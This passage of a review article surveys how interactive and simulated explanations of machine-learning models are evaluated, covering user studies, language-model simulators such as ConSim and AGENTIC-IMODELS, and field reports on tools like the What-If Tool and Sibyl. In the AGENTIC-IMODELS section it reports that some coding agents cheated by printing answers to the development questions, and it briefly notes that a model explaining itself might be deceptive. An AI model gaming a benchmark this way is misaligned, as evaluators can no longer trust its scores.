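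Schmude and colleagues analysed what participants said for six signs of understanding, such as being able to apply an idea or see it from another person's perspective. They did not measure task accuracy or how well participants could predict the algorithm. They judged that conversation led participants to engage more with the explainer and helped the explainer see more clearly what participants had understood. Participants could discuss whether the algorithm was fair, and those who understood it better did so in more detail.

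The content was identical, so extra facts cannot explain the greater engagement. However, with an average of ten people per form, the study provides better evidence of how people reason about such an algorithm than of how the forms rank. Even the text group could ask questions at the end, so its explanation was not completely static. The chart also explained a whole procedure, including human oversight, rather than how a prediction responds to a change in an input.

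Kölmel, Becker and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology ran a more tightly controlled test, published in 2026 as *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. They argue that earlier comparisons often confused the effect of control with the effect of information, because interactive users could learn things that static users never saw. Their 64 participants, all students of technical subjects, studied a random forest with five inputs labelled only A to E. Only three of the inputs affected the outcome.

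Each participant had half an hour with ten cases. For any case, they could request counterfactuals ten at a time, as often as they liked. The three groups differed only in who controlled the search. One group had sliders that made the search more or less likely to change a particular input, or prevented it from changing that input. For the second group, the program set the sliders at random, and for the third, the sliders stayed in a neutral position.

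| Measure | Neutral settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Own rating of understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Cases selected plus requests made | 63 | 99 | 124 |

The objective score combined three tasks: naming the inputs that mattered, predicting the outcome for new cases, and picking the change most likely to reverse an outcome. Scores did not differ significantly between groups, although the researchers had expected the random settings to work best. People who controlled the sliders looked at twice as much as those with neutral settings but learned no more, and they found the work harder and more frustrating. They also excluded about a third of the inputs from the search, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as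 an attempt to keep the task manageable.

Each group had about 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of user control over neutral settings, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from roughly −1.2 to +0.6 points. The gains in the admissions experiment would be 1.3 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, well outside that interval. However, high scores in all three groups left limited room for improvement, and five inputs may be too few for control over the search to matter.

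The two experiments also tested different kinds of interaction. None of the KIT participants could edit an input and see the new prediction, but all of them could request new explanations, so even the group with neutral settings had some interaction. The KIT sliders steered the search for counterfactuals, much as a Glass-Box user does by asking "Why despite age?". In the admissions experiment, participants used sliders to change the applicants' attributes, which is a what-if query, although Kölmel and colleagues describe those sliders as adjusting weights in the explanation. The KIT result is good evidence that extra controls can be a burden, but it doesn't show whether direct what-if queries would beat a static explanation with the same number of predictions.

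### Answering from a stored set of rules

An interface can reduce the burden on users by explaining each edited case. With a local surrogate, this usually means drawing a new sample around the edited case and refitting the surrogate, which takes time. *BARBiE* (Kumu, Smith and Zaiane, 2026) presents a system that avoids this repeated work by keeping the rules it found around the original case.

BARBiE generates artificial cases near the one in question, has the black box classify them, and learns if-then rules from the results. Each rule comes with its support (the share of artificial cases that meet the conditions and have the stated outcome), its confidence (among cases that meet the conditions, the share with that outcome), and a p-value for the association. BARBiE gives an explanation only if the rules assign the original case the same class as the black box does.

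In the example of the hospital's 60% flag, suppose the sample contains every combination of a, b and age group (under 70 or at least 70) equally often. The rule "a, b and at least 70: flagged" then has a support of 12.5%, and "no b: not flagged" has a support of 50%. Both have a confidence of 100%. For the 75-year-old with both conditions, only the first rule applies. If the user removes b, the second rule applies instead. BARBiE can explain the new result at once because it learned the second rule along with the first.

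In *Explaining Decisions of Black-box Models using Association Rules*, Motallebi Shabestari (2020) described the design before anyone had built it. His version gets the new class from the black box and uses the stored rules only to explain it. A search for counterfactuals can also reuse the sample, because the black box has already classified it. In his example, a user asks why a model rates a black 2010 Toyota Corolla as cheap, then asks for a similar car that it rates as expensive. The system finds a black 2010 Camry among the cases it already has.

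Rules become unreliable far from the original case, where few sampled cases support them, so Motallebi Shabestari proposed drawing a new sample for distant edits. He left it to future experiments to determine how far the old rules can be trusted. LIME's surrogate can also be reused for edited cases, since anyone can put an edited patient into a local formula such as −3.5 + 2.5a + 2.0b, although he argued that it cannot because a linear model consists only of coefficients. The advantage of rules is that a different reason can apply after the edit, whereas the formula gives b the same weight whether or not a is present.

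Kumu and colleagues asked users to rate how informative, understandable, trustworthy and satisfying the explanations were. Across the tasks, users rated BARBiE higher than LIME, SHAP and BARBE, an earlier system that also uses rules but lacks interaction. The comparison with BARBE is more relevant here because LIME and SHAP also differ from BARBiE in the form of explanation.

All of these ratings are opinions, and BARBiE gave its users access to more explanations than a static method would. In Hase and Bansal's tests, ratings predicted understanding poorly. In the KIT experiment, the group with neutral settings rated its own understanding highest but did not score significantly better on the questions. Kölmel and colleagues cite an insurance study by Bove and colleagues (2022) in which interactive features raised satisfaction but not objective understanding.

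### Asking in conversation

Typed questions also save users from having to find the right control. One study compared TalkToModel, which translates such questions into operations on a model, with a point-and-click dashboard. Of 45 healthcare workers, 73% agreed that they would rather use TalkToModel for a disease prediction task, and 85% of 13 machine learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. Of the questions they completed, the professionals answered 100% correctly with TalkToModel and 62.5% with the dashboard.

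The preferences are opinions, while the correct answers measure whether participants could use the tool to find a fact about the model. Participants did not have to predict the model's behavior unaided. The dashboard was also interactive, so the study compares two interactive tools and includes no static explanation. Since both tools gave access to information about the same model, the professionals' advantage probably came from finding the relevant answer more easily.

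InterroLang tested whether people could work out a text classifier's hidden prediction from explanations. Participants did so more reliably after a dialogue than after a single explanation. Free-text reasons and feature attributions both helped. However, very few people took part, and a dialogue contains more explanations than a one-off answer, so participants may simply have benefited from seeing more. The success of the free-text reasons is also suspect, because the language model that writes them receives the predicted label and can easily reveal it.

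*Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should help people understand it over many turns of conversation. The model would estimate what the user already knows and adapt its explanations accordingly. In the stroke audits, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra examined a separate model and delivered a report. Kim and colleagues hope that a cooperative model could teach people concepts they do not yet have. They accept that conversation may make explanations less complete, and that it is less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where the model might be deceptive.

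Their main worry is evaluation. The user's replies determine what the model explains next, so if one person learns a great deal and another learns nothing, the difference may come from the explanations, the questions, or what each person already knew. A static attribution avoids this problem because researchers can show every participant the same numbers.

Critics can object that every conversation is different and hard to reproduce. This objection applies more to free-text explanations, which a language model may word differently each time even if the user repeats the question exactly, than to what-if queries to a fixed model, which anyone with the log can rerun and should get the same predictions. Researchers could make the content repeatable by showing one person's recorded conversation to many others and testing what they learn from it. But the new readers would be getting answers to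 someone else's questions, which would lose the main advantage that Kim and colleagues claim for conversation, that it adapts to the user.

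## Experiments in which language models stand in for users

People remember what they learn in one trial, so a researcher comparing ten explanations needs new participants for each. A language model starts every trial in the same state, so researchers can repeat a test thousands of times and change only the explanation. These tests also cost very little. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, whereas the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed 3,800 people.

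In these experiments, a language model takes the participant's place in a simulation test. Its prompt contains a description of the task, some examples with the black box's predictions, and explanations. The language model then predicts the black box's output for new inputs. Its score is the share of its predictions that match the black box's, and the control is the same prompt without explanations. Because the language model cannot query the black box, these experiments test static explanations and printed surrogates, but not the benefit of choosing one's own queries.

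### Training a student on explanations

Before language models could learn a task from a prompt, researchers trained a new model to stand in for the user. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) call the black box the teacher and train a second model, the student, to reproduce its predictions. One student trains only on texts and the teacher's predictions, while another also gets explanations, given as highlighted words. Neither gets explanations during testing, so the highlights cannot leak the answer. They measure the value of the explanations by the difference in accuracy between the two students.

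How much the highlights help also depends on how the student uses them. Pruthi and colleagues tested two methods, first with human teachers, who had labelled film reviews and highlighted the passages that supported their labels. One method pushes the student's attention (the weight it gives to each word) towards the highlighted words. With 600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. The other method trains the student to predict the highlights as a second task, and it left accuracy almost unchanged, at 75.2%.

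Pruthi and colleagues then compared seven attribution methods. The methods differed widely in which words they ranked as important. The top tenth of words from any two methods overlapped by 11% to 49%, compared with 10% for a random choice. Student models learned most from integrated gradients and from explanations based on the teacher's attention, and least from LIME and plain gradients. The ranking was fairly stable across different kinds of student.

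An explanation could score highly on this measure by listing all the teacher's weights, which would let the student copy the teacher perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues ruled this out by allowing only forms that people can read, such as highlighted words. The score itself does not penalise an explanation for being too long for a person to read.

*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) builds on this method and states the method's key assumption, that a student model trained with good explanations will simulate the teacher better than one trained with bad explanations or none. Explanations that help a student model may not help people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that Pruthi and colleagues' results with people differed significantly from their results with trained student models. One possible reason is that student models can train on thousands of examples, while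 the participants in Hase and Bansal's tests saw 16 or 32.

### ConSim and concept explanations

*ConSim* replaces the trained student with a language model that learns from its prompt. It tests explanations that describe a text classifier in terms of concepts, which are patterns in the numbers the network computes just before its final step. Researchers usually label a concept with the words that activate it most. For a classifier that infers professions from short biographies, an explanation might be that the concept "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" supports the prediction "dentist". Finding such concepts requires access to the network's internals, so someone who can only query the classifier could not produce these explanations.

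Each trial uses 40 texts, 20 as examples and 20 for the test. The black box classifies half of the 40 correctly and half wrongly. The simulator may get a list of the concepts that matter for each class, and sometimes also the concepts behind each example's prediction. It gets no explanations for the test texts.

ConSim ranks the methods by treating every setting as a vote. A method ranks higher the more rivals it beats in at least half of the settings. The highest-ranked concept extraction methods were non-negative matrix factorisation, sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition did worse than no explanation. The order was consistent across data sets, classifiers and simulators. Because the votes don't reflect the size of a win, a method can rank first with a tiny lead.

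### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A September 2026 replication by Poché and colleagues used six data sets and four newer simulators, and tested feature attributions and free-text reasons as well as concept explanations. It found broadly the same ranking of concept methods. However, explanations made little difference when the prompt gave the real class names. Three of the four simulators averaged between 0.64 and 0.68 both with and without explanations. Concepts generally added one to three percentage points, attributions helped significantly with only one simulator, and free-text reasons helped significantly with none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations than without.

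Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly classify the texts themselves instead of working out what the black box would do. They also tested prompts that contained only the task and the class names, with no examples, predictions or explanations. On several data sets, simulators still scored above 0.7. Because half of the black box's predictions in the sample are errors, the score is

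$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{agreement where the black box is right}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{agreement where it is wrong})$$

A simulator that always gave the true class would score only 0.5, as in Hase and Bansal's tests. To reach 0.7, a simulator that matched every correct prediction would still have to match 40% of the errors. The simulators therefore reproduced at least 40% of the mistakes of a classifier they had no information about, probably because both misclassify the same ambiguous texts. A score of 0.7 with explanations is thus no evidence that the explanations helped the simulator predict the classifier's outputs.

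This tendency is clearest in the IMDB film reviews. Given only the task and the class names, every simulator identified the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, but they agreed with the black box between 45% and 53% of the time, whatever the prompt contained.

The quality of the explanation also mattered surprisingly little. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder gave the sensible dentistry concept quoted above. SVD's main concept for dentists was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counted as evidence against that class, yet both methods scored 0.712. Explicitly telling simulators to reproduce the classifier's output, even where their own answers would differ, generally lowered their scores.

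Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the suspicion that simulators ignore explanations when they can solve the task themselves, because a simulator that cannot solve the task needs the explanation more. Poché and colleagues caution that these results do not prove that simulators ignore explanations. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters and did not let them reason before answering. A larger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would probably also be better at solving the task.

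The rankings of attribution methods were no more informative. LIME ranked first of ten here, although it was among the least useful methods for Pruthi and colleagues' students. Its average lead over the others was at most 0.4 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant.

### Hidden class names

ConSim also has a version that blocks this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". An explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. In the replication, the baseline that does only this beat the best concept method by 2.2 percentage points and the prompt without explanations by 13.8. With real class names, its lead over the prompt without explanations was only 0.2 points.

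Real concepts can leak the labels in the same way. If "Dentistry, teeth" supports Class_0, the simulator can infer what Class_0 is. Removing class names from the explanations would not prevent this, because related words also reveal the classes. This casts doubt on the original ranking, because in the replication the concept methods differed clearly mainly when class names were hidden. The top-ranked methods may be the ones whose concepts are easiest to recognise as names for the classes.

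Poché and colleagues recommend several changes besides the class-naming baseline:

- Include more of the black box's errors than would occur naturally, so that solving the task earns less credit.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that simulators cannot solve from prior knowledge.
- Use several simulators, report each one's results separately, and prefer the more capable ones.
- Repeat each trial often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.

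### Attributions against a model's own reasoning

A simulator can also predict a black box's answers to questions, rather than the classes it assigns. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, uses this to compare attributions with the reasons that language models generate for their own answers. The black boxes were three small language models that answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, received a question and the black box's answer, then predicted the black box's answer to a second question about the same passage. It did this once with an explanation of the first answer and once without. The second question could be about something quite different, so this is a looser kind of counterfactual simulation than predicting the output after an edit to one input.

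The attribution method altered parts of the passage to find the sentence and the word that most influenced the answer. A fixed template then put the result into words, for example "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentence. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
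|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

One example shows why single words fail. When asked who patented a high-pressure engine in 1805, one model answered "Arthur Woolf", and the most influential word was "Arthur", which does not help anyone predict the model's next answer. The third row is more surprising, because its explanations contain everything in the second row's plus one word, yet give a smaller gain for every model. When the researchers repeated the Llama test with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, both kinds of explanation gave a gain of 3.9 points, so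 the difference seems to be specific to GPT-5-mini. The gain from reasoning was more consistent across the two simulators, at 17.9 points with DeepSeek-R1.

Much of that gain may come from information about the passage rather than about the black box. According to the method's description, the simulator sees the passage, but the published prompts have no place for it. If the simulator did not have the passage, any explanation that quoted or summarised it would help. In one example, a model's reasoning mentioned that an Office of Western Medicine was founded in 1263. The second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, which the passage did not say. GPT-5-mini predicted "1890" without the reasoning, but correctly predicted that the model would give no answer when it had the reasoning.

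For Llama, randomly chosen sentences raised accuracy by only 4.5 points, so the attribution method did select more useful ones. The researchers also gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. A model's own reasoning helped most, but its average advantage over the reasoning of the other two was only 1.3 to 3.1 points. Reasoning from any competent reader of the passage would therefore have provided most of the benefit.

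Attributions did less well in a test with trained student models. A student trained on Llama's reasoning as well as its answers predicted new answers 15.3 points more accurately than one trained on the answers alone, and for Mistral the gain was 3.3 points. Training on the most influential sentences changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. A highlighted sentence may help a simulator with the next question about the same passage without helping it learn anything general about the model.

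### Models written for a language model to read

Prior knowledge is less of a problem with invented data whose inputs have no meaningful names. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses such data to test whether a language model can work out a predictive model's behaviour from its printed form. The test score is the share of questions that GPT-4o answers correctly from the printed text alone. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, tries to raise this score by repeatedly rewriting a program that fits models to tables and prints them as text. The agent also tries to improve the accuracy of the program's models on 65 data sets, relative to other programs, and it receives both scores after each change.

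To build a question, the researchers generate data from a known formula, fit the model, and print it. One printed result is *y* = 2.98*x*<sub>0</sub> + 1.97*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.03*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.01. GPT-4o might have to say what this model predicts when *x*<sub>0</sub> is 2 and the other inputs are 0. A program checks the answer, 5.97, allowing for small numerical errors. There are 200 questions of six kinds:

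| Kind of question | Number | The same kind of question about the risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs matter | 32 | Does age affect the prediction? |
| Single predictions | 43 | What is the output for a 75-year-old with both conditions? |
| Effects of a change | 32 | How much does removing b lower it? |
| Inputs that give a stated output | 28 | From what age is the output 1.0 if both conditions are present? |
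| Structure of the model | 28 | Does the formula take more than ten operations? |
| Predictions from complicated functions | 37 | What is the output with a and b, given their joint effect? |

The coding agents could see 43 of the questions during development, and the researchers kept 157 for the final test. Across all the models tried, the easiest development questions were about importance. GPT-4o named the most important input correctly 97% of the time, but found the input value that gives a stated output only 25% of the time. On a formula with a joint term of 1.5, the same size as in the risk model, it predicted correctly 50% of the time. A list of important inputs would answer the easy questions but not most of the others.

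Singh and colleagues' agents found models that did well on both scores. TabPFN, a large network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, was the most accurate of the existing methods, but GPT-4o correctly answered only 17% of the final questions about it. GPT-4o correctly answered 71% for HingeEBM, a new model that was almost as accurate as TabPFN, and 80% for another new model that was less accurate. Some agents cheated by printing answers to the development questions, which Singh and colleagues detected using the 157 unseen questions.

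The new models also helped other agents analyse data. On 13 research questions with reference analyses by experts, four agents scored between 8% and 73% higher when they had the new models, and the weakest agent gained the most. GPT-4o graded the analyses, and the agents were analysing data for themselves, so the result does not show that people would benefit.

### A printed formula and a hidden correction

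HingeEBM achieves its two good scores partly by printing a different model from the one it uses to predict. It first fits a sum of straight lines with bends, and if much of the variation remains unexplained, it fits a second, more complicated model to the errors. Its predictions use both parts, but the printed text omits the second and replaces each bent line with a straight one. The text is also wrongly headed "Ridge Regression", the name of a standard linear method.

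In one demonstration, the true effect of an input *x*<sub>2</sub> had a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it. The hidden part captured this bend, but the printed formula gave a single slope of 1.54. Someone using the formula to predict the effect of raising *x*<sub>2</sub> from −2 to −1 would expect an increase of 1.54, but the true increase is 0.3. One what-if query to the full model would reveal the discrepancy.

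The printed formula is therefore a surrogate, and needs a fidelity score like any other. The test questions do not provide one for real use, because they come from invented data, while the accuracy score comes from the 65 data sets. The hidden part may contribute little on simple invented data, but on real data it can raise accuracy in ways that a reader of the formula cannot see. Rudin objects to this in surrogate explanations, and here the reader may not even know that a second model exists. Not all the new models work this way. A decision tree with four end points also scored 71%, though it was much less accurate than HingeEBM.

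### Whether people could simulate the same models

Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures what people can understand. It may do so to some extent, because the coding agents often improved the score by strictly limiting the number of inputs, terms or splits, and small models are easier for people too. *ConSim* also cites a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues in which conclusions drawn from language models tended to agree with those from human participants.

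But different things are difficult for people and language models. In the experiment by Slack, Friedler and colleagues, people ran decision trees more accurately than logistic regressions (77% against 64%). GPT-4o did about equally well on the four-ended tree (71%) and on ordinary linear regression (69%). The questions were not the same, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a format can make the task much harder for people while hardly affecting a language model's accuracy. Length probably also affects them differently, since a language model can process a long table of values without getting tired or losing its place.

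Scores also depend on which language model is used. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, the predictive models' new scores correlated strongly with the old ones (0.83), but HingeEBM's score fell to 50% on the development questions and TabPFN's to about zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printed text lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. Such scores can therefore help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, but they cannot replace those tests.

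## Reports from practical use

In most experiments, researchers choose both the model and the questions. Reports from practical use describe people who had their own model to check or their own decisions to make. These reports can show which questions people ask and which features of a tool they ignore. But few of them include a comparison group, so they can't show whether questioning a model improved anyone's understanding of it.

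### Developers looking for faults

Google released the What-If Tool in 2018 for people who build models. According to Google's announcement, *The What-If Tool* (2018), developers often had to write one-off code to answer what-if questions. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, describe its design and three cases of its use. Users can edit a record and rerun the model, plot the prediction as one input varies, compare two models, or find the most similar recorded case with a different prediction. The tool's developers had also hoped to reach journalists and activists, but the tool requires a trained model and a data set, so its audience ended up being more technical.

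A demonstration with census data shows why it helps to combine these operations. A neural network predicted whether people earned at least $50,000 a year, and gave one person with capital gains of $3,411 a score of 0.336. Raising the gains to $20,000 raised the score to 0.991. Yet the most similar person with a positive prediction had no capital gains. A plot over the whole range of gains showed that the network associated small gains, but not zero gains, with low income. Someone who had only tried $20,000 might have concluded that higher gains always raise the score.

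In one of the three reported cases, a researcher at a large technology company examined a model already in production. The researcher edited individual records, then plotted the effect of each input. The curve for one input that should have mattered was flat for every record. A bug had kept that input from reaching the model in live use, and nobody had noticed. The researcher found the fault quickly with what-if queries, but Baseline Shapley values would also have revealed it, since the input's value would have been zero for every record.

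In another case, an engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's later health measurement from an earlier one. One version almost always gave higher predictions. The engineer plotted the training data and found that a bug had swapped the first and last measurements. The usual accuracy tests had looked normal because the test data contained the same error. The tool helped through comparison and plotting, not through edits to a patient's record.

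In the last case, MIT students studied stop-and-frisk encounters by the Boston police. They trained a linear model on records from 2011 to 2015 to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person they stopped. The students had not planned to look closely at the officer's identity. But for many encounters, the most similar encounter with the opposite prediction differed only in the officer, apart from the date and time. They concluded that the officer was the most important input, ahead of age, gender and race.

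The search did lead the students to a question they had not thought to ask, but the tool's measure of similarity made this result more likely. If two cases differ in a category, the tool adds to the distance between them the probability that two random cases would share the same value. With 100 equally active officers, a different officer adds only 0.01. If 80% of the people stopped were men, a different sex would add 0.68. The search therefore favours cases with a different officer, and its results cannot show that the officer matters most. To show that, the students would have needed to compare the sizes of the effects.

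Wexler and colleagues chose these cases to show what the tool can do, and do not report how often people searched for faults without finding any. As in the KIT experiment, more interaction was not always better. Wexler and colleagues report that moving the threshold for a positive prediction originally rearranged all the data points on the screen at once, which users found confusing. The developers replaced the moving points with simpler tables and curves.

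### A sandbox for child welfare screeners

People who use predictions at work may have only minutes, unlike developers, who can spend hours on one model. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child welfare screeners in a Colorado county, who decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate. A team spends five to ten minutes on each case. A linear model with 461 inputs gives each child a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted probability that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

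In interviews, screeners said they wanted to know what could change about a child to reduce the risk. The model could not be used to determine this because it had not learned causal relationships. Zytek and colleagues nevertheless built a sandbox for what-if queries, where screeners could change up to four factors (the model's inputs) and see the new score. A table also showed how the score would change if each yes-or-no factor were reversed. Other pages showed the SHAP contribution of each factor, the importance of factors across all cases, and the typical factor values for children with a given score.

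Thirteen screeners then used Sibyl on case descriptions from past reports and marked which pages had helped. Twelve data scientists and social scientists with no screening experience did the same. The table gives the share of case analyses in which participants called each page helpful.

| Page | Screeners (73 analyses) | Others (75 analyses) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor contributions | 91.8% | 90.7% |
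| Typical values for each score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Overall factor importance | 0% | 0% |

The screeners clearly preferred static feature contributions to the sandbox for what-if queries. Zytek and colleagues suggest that screeners had too little time for several pages and that the sandbox helps only someone with a specific question in mind. The contributions also matched the screeners' normal work, which already included listing factors that raise or lower a child's risk.

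Some aspects of the study favoured the contributions. The page showing them opened by default, so screeners had to leave it to use the sandbox. The model was also linear, so the sandbox, unlike edits to the risk model, probably had no joint effects to reveal.

Redundant factors made the sandbox harder to use. The model had one input for a child's age and others for age groups, so a screener could raise a child's age without changing the age group. One participant was unsure whether the program would update the related factors automatically. Zytek and colleagues later merged such factors on the screen.

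When the screeners first saw a mock-up of the sandbox, they worried that people would read it as advice or as evidence of what causes abuse. They thought it would be more useful for reviewing the model's predictions and people's decisions than for making those decisions. A reviewer has more time and is more likely to start with a specific question, such as why a child with several previous reports got a low score.

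The ratings do not show whether either page improved understanding or decisions. Zytek and colleagues did not test whether screeners could predict the model's output. They used artificial factor values for privacy, so they had no real outcomes to check the decisions against.

They seem to have taken the ratings seriously in their next project. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists five pages for engineers who decide whether a turbine's brake pads need inspection. The pages again include SHAP contributions, but not a sandbox. The engineers can compare a turbine's readings and predictions at different times, which is similar to a what-if comparison but uses real changes.

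The team had also concluded that formal user studies take too much of people's time and miss much of the complexity of real decisions. They planned, for example, to record how many of the model's alerts engineers investigated further and compare this with similar past periods. That would measure real work, but it could not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model itself.

### Clinicians and conversational tools

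The screeners' worry about causal misreadings was justified. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) identifies what-if analysis as a recurring feature of medical software and cites several systems that offer it. One interviewee described changing the drugs and doses for a patient with high blood pressure to "see how these changes affect the patient's blood pressure". A predictive model would show only how its own output changes with the inputs. The paper warns designers about correlated inputs but presents the interviewee's remark as an argument for the feature.

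*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed report from hospitals in China. In the study, 16 doctors and nurses assessed kidney patients or the risk of premature birth, with and without a system called AICare. The system plots a patient's predicted risk over time and lists the most influential factors, and clinicians can open each factor to see its history. These features let clinicians question a prediction by exploring the patient's record, but not by editing it.

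Clinicians reported a lower workload and more confidence with AICare, but they were not significantly more accurate. The eight clinicians whose accuracy the researchers could check were right 72.5% of the time with the system and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The control condition had no AI, so the study cannot isolate the effect of interaction.

In screen recordings of the system in use, senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve more than three times as often as junior ones. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as experts testing the model's reasoning. They may be right, but the analysis included only three junior clinicians, and pointer movements do not show what someone is thinking.

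*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compares a chat assistant with a dashboard in a study of five participants. All five correctly answered a question about changing one input with both interfaces. They all rated the assistant at least as easy to use as the dashboard, though the participant with the most clinical experience rated the two equally. Because the study is so small, it mainly shows that people can manage simple what-if questions in either form. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) also presents a new interface, but it illustrates it with made-up scenarios in which a user edits loan applications and wine measurements, and it doesn't report actual use.

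### Auditing a language model's medical estimates

Supervision can also begin before anyone uses a model's predictions for patients. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, fitted surrogates to the answers of the language models GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are old by now, so the results may not apply to current ones.

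For heart disease, Han and colleagues chose 20 known risk factors and generated 20,000 imaginary patients. They gave each measurement a wide range that included normal and abnormal values, and made each category, such as smoker or non-smoker, equally common. A program turned each patient into a short description and asked each language model ten times for the risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. The researchers then fitted a linear regression to the 200,000 answers from each model.

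Some coefficients contradicted medical knowledge. For example, high uric acid is associated with heart disease, but it slightly lowered Gemini's estimates. Other coefficients differed greatly between models but had little effect on the estimates. The coefficient for waist-to-hip ratio was nine times as large for Claude as for GPT-4, but raising the ratio by 0.1 increased Claude's estimate by only about 0.4 percentage points.

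The clearest bias appeared in a second experiment, on kidney function, which doctors estimate from age, sex and blood creatinine. A 2009 equation also added 15.9% for Black patients, an adjustment scientists have since rejected. Han and colleagues included race in 20,000 new descriptions and fitted a regression of the same form as the equation. If a patient was Black instead of White, GPT-4's estimate was 15.3% higher, Claude's 22.7% higher and Gemini's 0.8% higher. Such overestimates could delay the diagnosis of kidney disease.

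This evidence is stronger than ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS because Han and colleagues drew race independently of the other inputs, so race could not stand in for age or creatinine in the surrogate. However, the coefficient for race is an average effect, and the bias might be larger for some patients than for others. An auditor could check this by changing only the race in individual patient descriptions. As with TREPAN, independent draws can produce unlikely cases, such as someone with diabetes and normal blood sugar.

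The heart disease surrogates had an R² of 0.68 to 0.88, so they missed a substantial part of the variation in at least one model's answers. Han and colleagues also tested how well the surrogates predicted real outcomes for 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a long-term health study. They compared the surrogates with the Pooled Cohort Equations, a standard US risk formula, using the C-index, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk (0.5 is no better than guessing).

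| Predictor | C-index | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for GPT-4 | 0.736 | 13.7% |
| Surrogate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.740 | 11.8% |
| Surrogate for Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.732 | 7.9% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.727 | 7.9% |

The surrogates ranked people slightly better than the standard formula, apparently because they had additional inputs. When the GPT-4 surrogate had only the standard formula's inputs, its C-index fell to 0.724. The predicted risks were also too high on average, since only 6.4% of people had a heart attack or stroke within ten years.

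Some predicted risks are impossible. With the published coefficients for GPT-4, a healthy 40-year-old woman who has never smoked gets a risk of about −11%. The formula adds terms on the percentage scale, so the total can fall below zero, whereas a formula in log-odds always gives a risk above zero. The C-index does not detect impossible values because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

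A surrogate that faithfully approximates a bad language model should also predict real outcomes badly. Han and colleagues instead treat poor prediction as a sign that the surrogate has failed to approximate the model, and argue that its coefficients would then be uninformative. An auditor needs to know the surrogate's fidelity to the model, while its accuracy on real patients matters to anyone who wants to use it for predictions.

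The surrogates can run on their own. They give the same answer every time, are about 900 to 2,100 times as fast as the language models, and are available as an online calculator. Unlimited queries can let others copy a model without permission, so owners may restrict queries.
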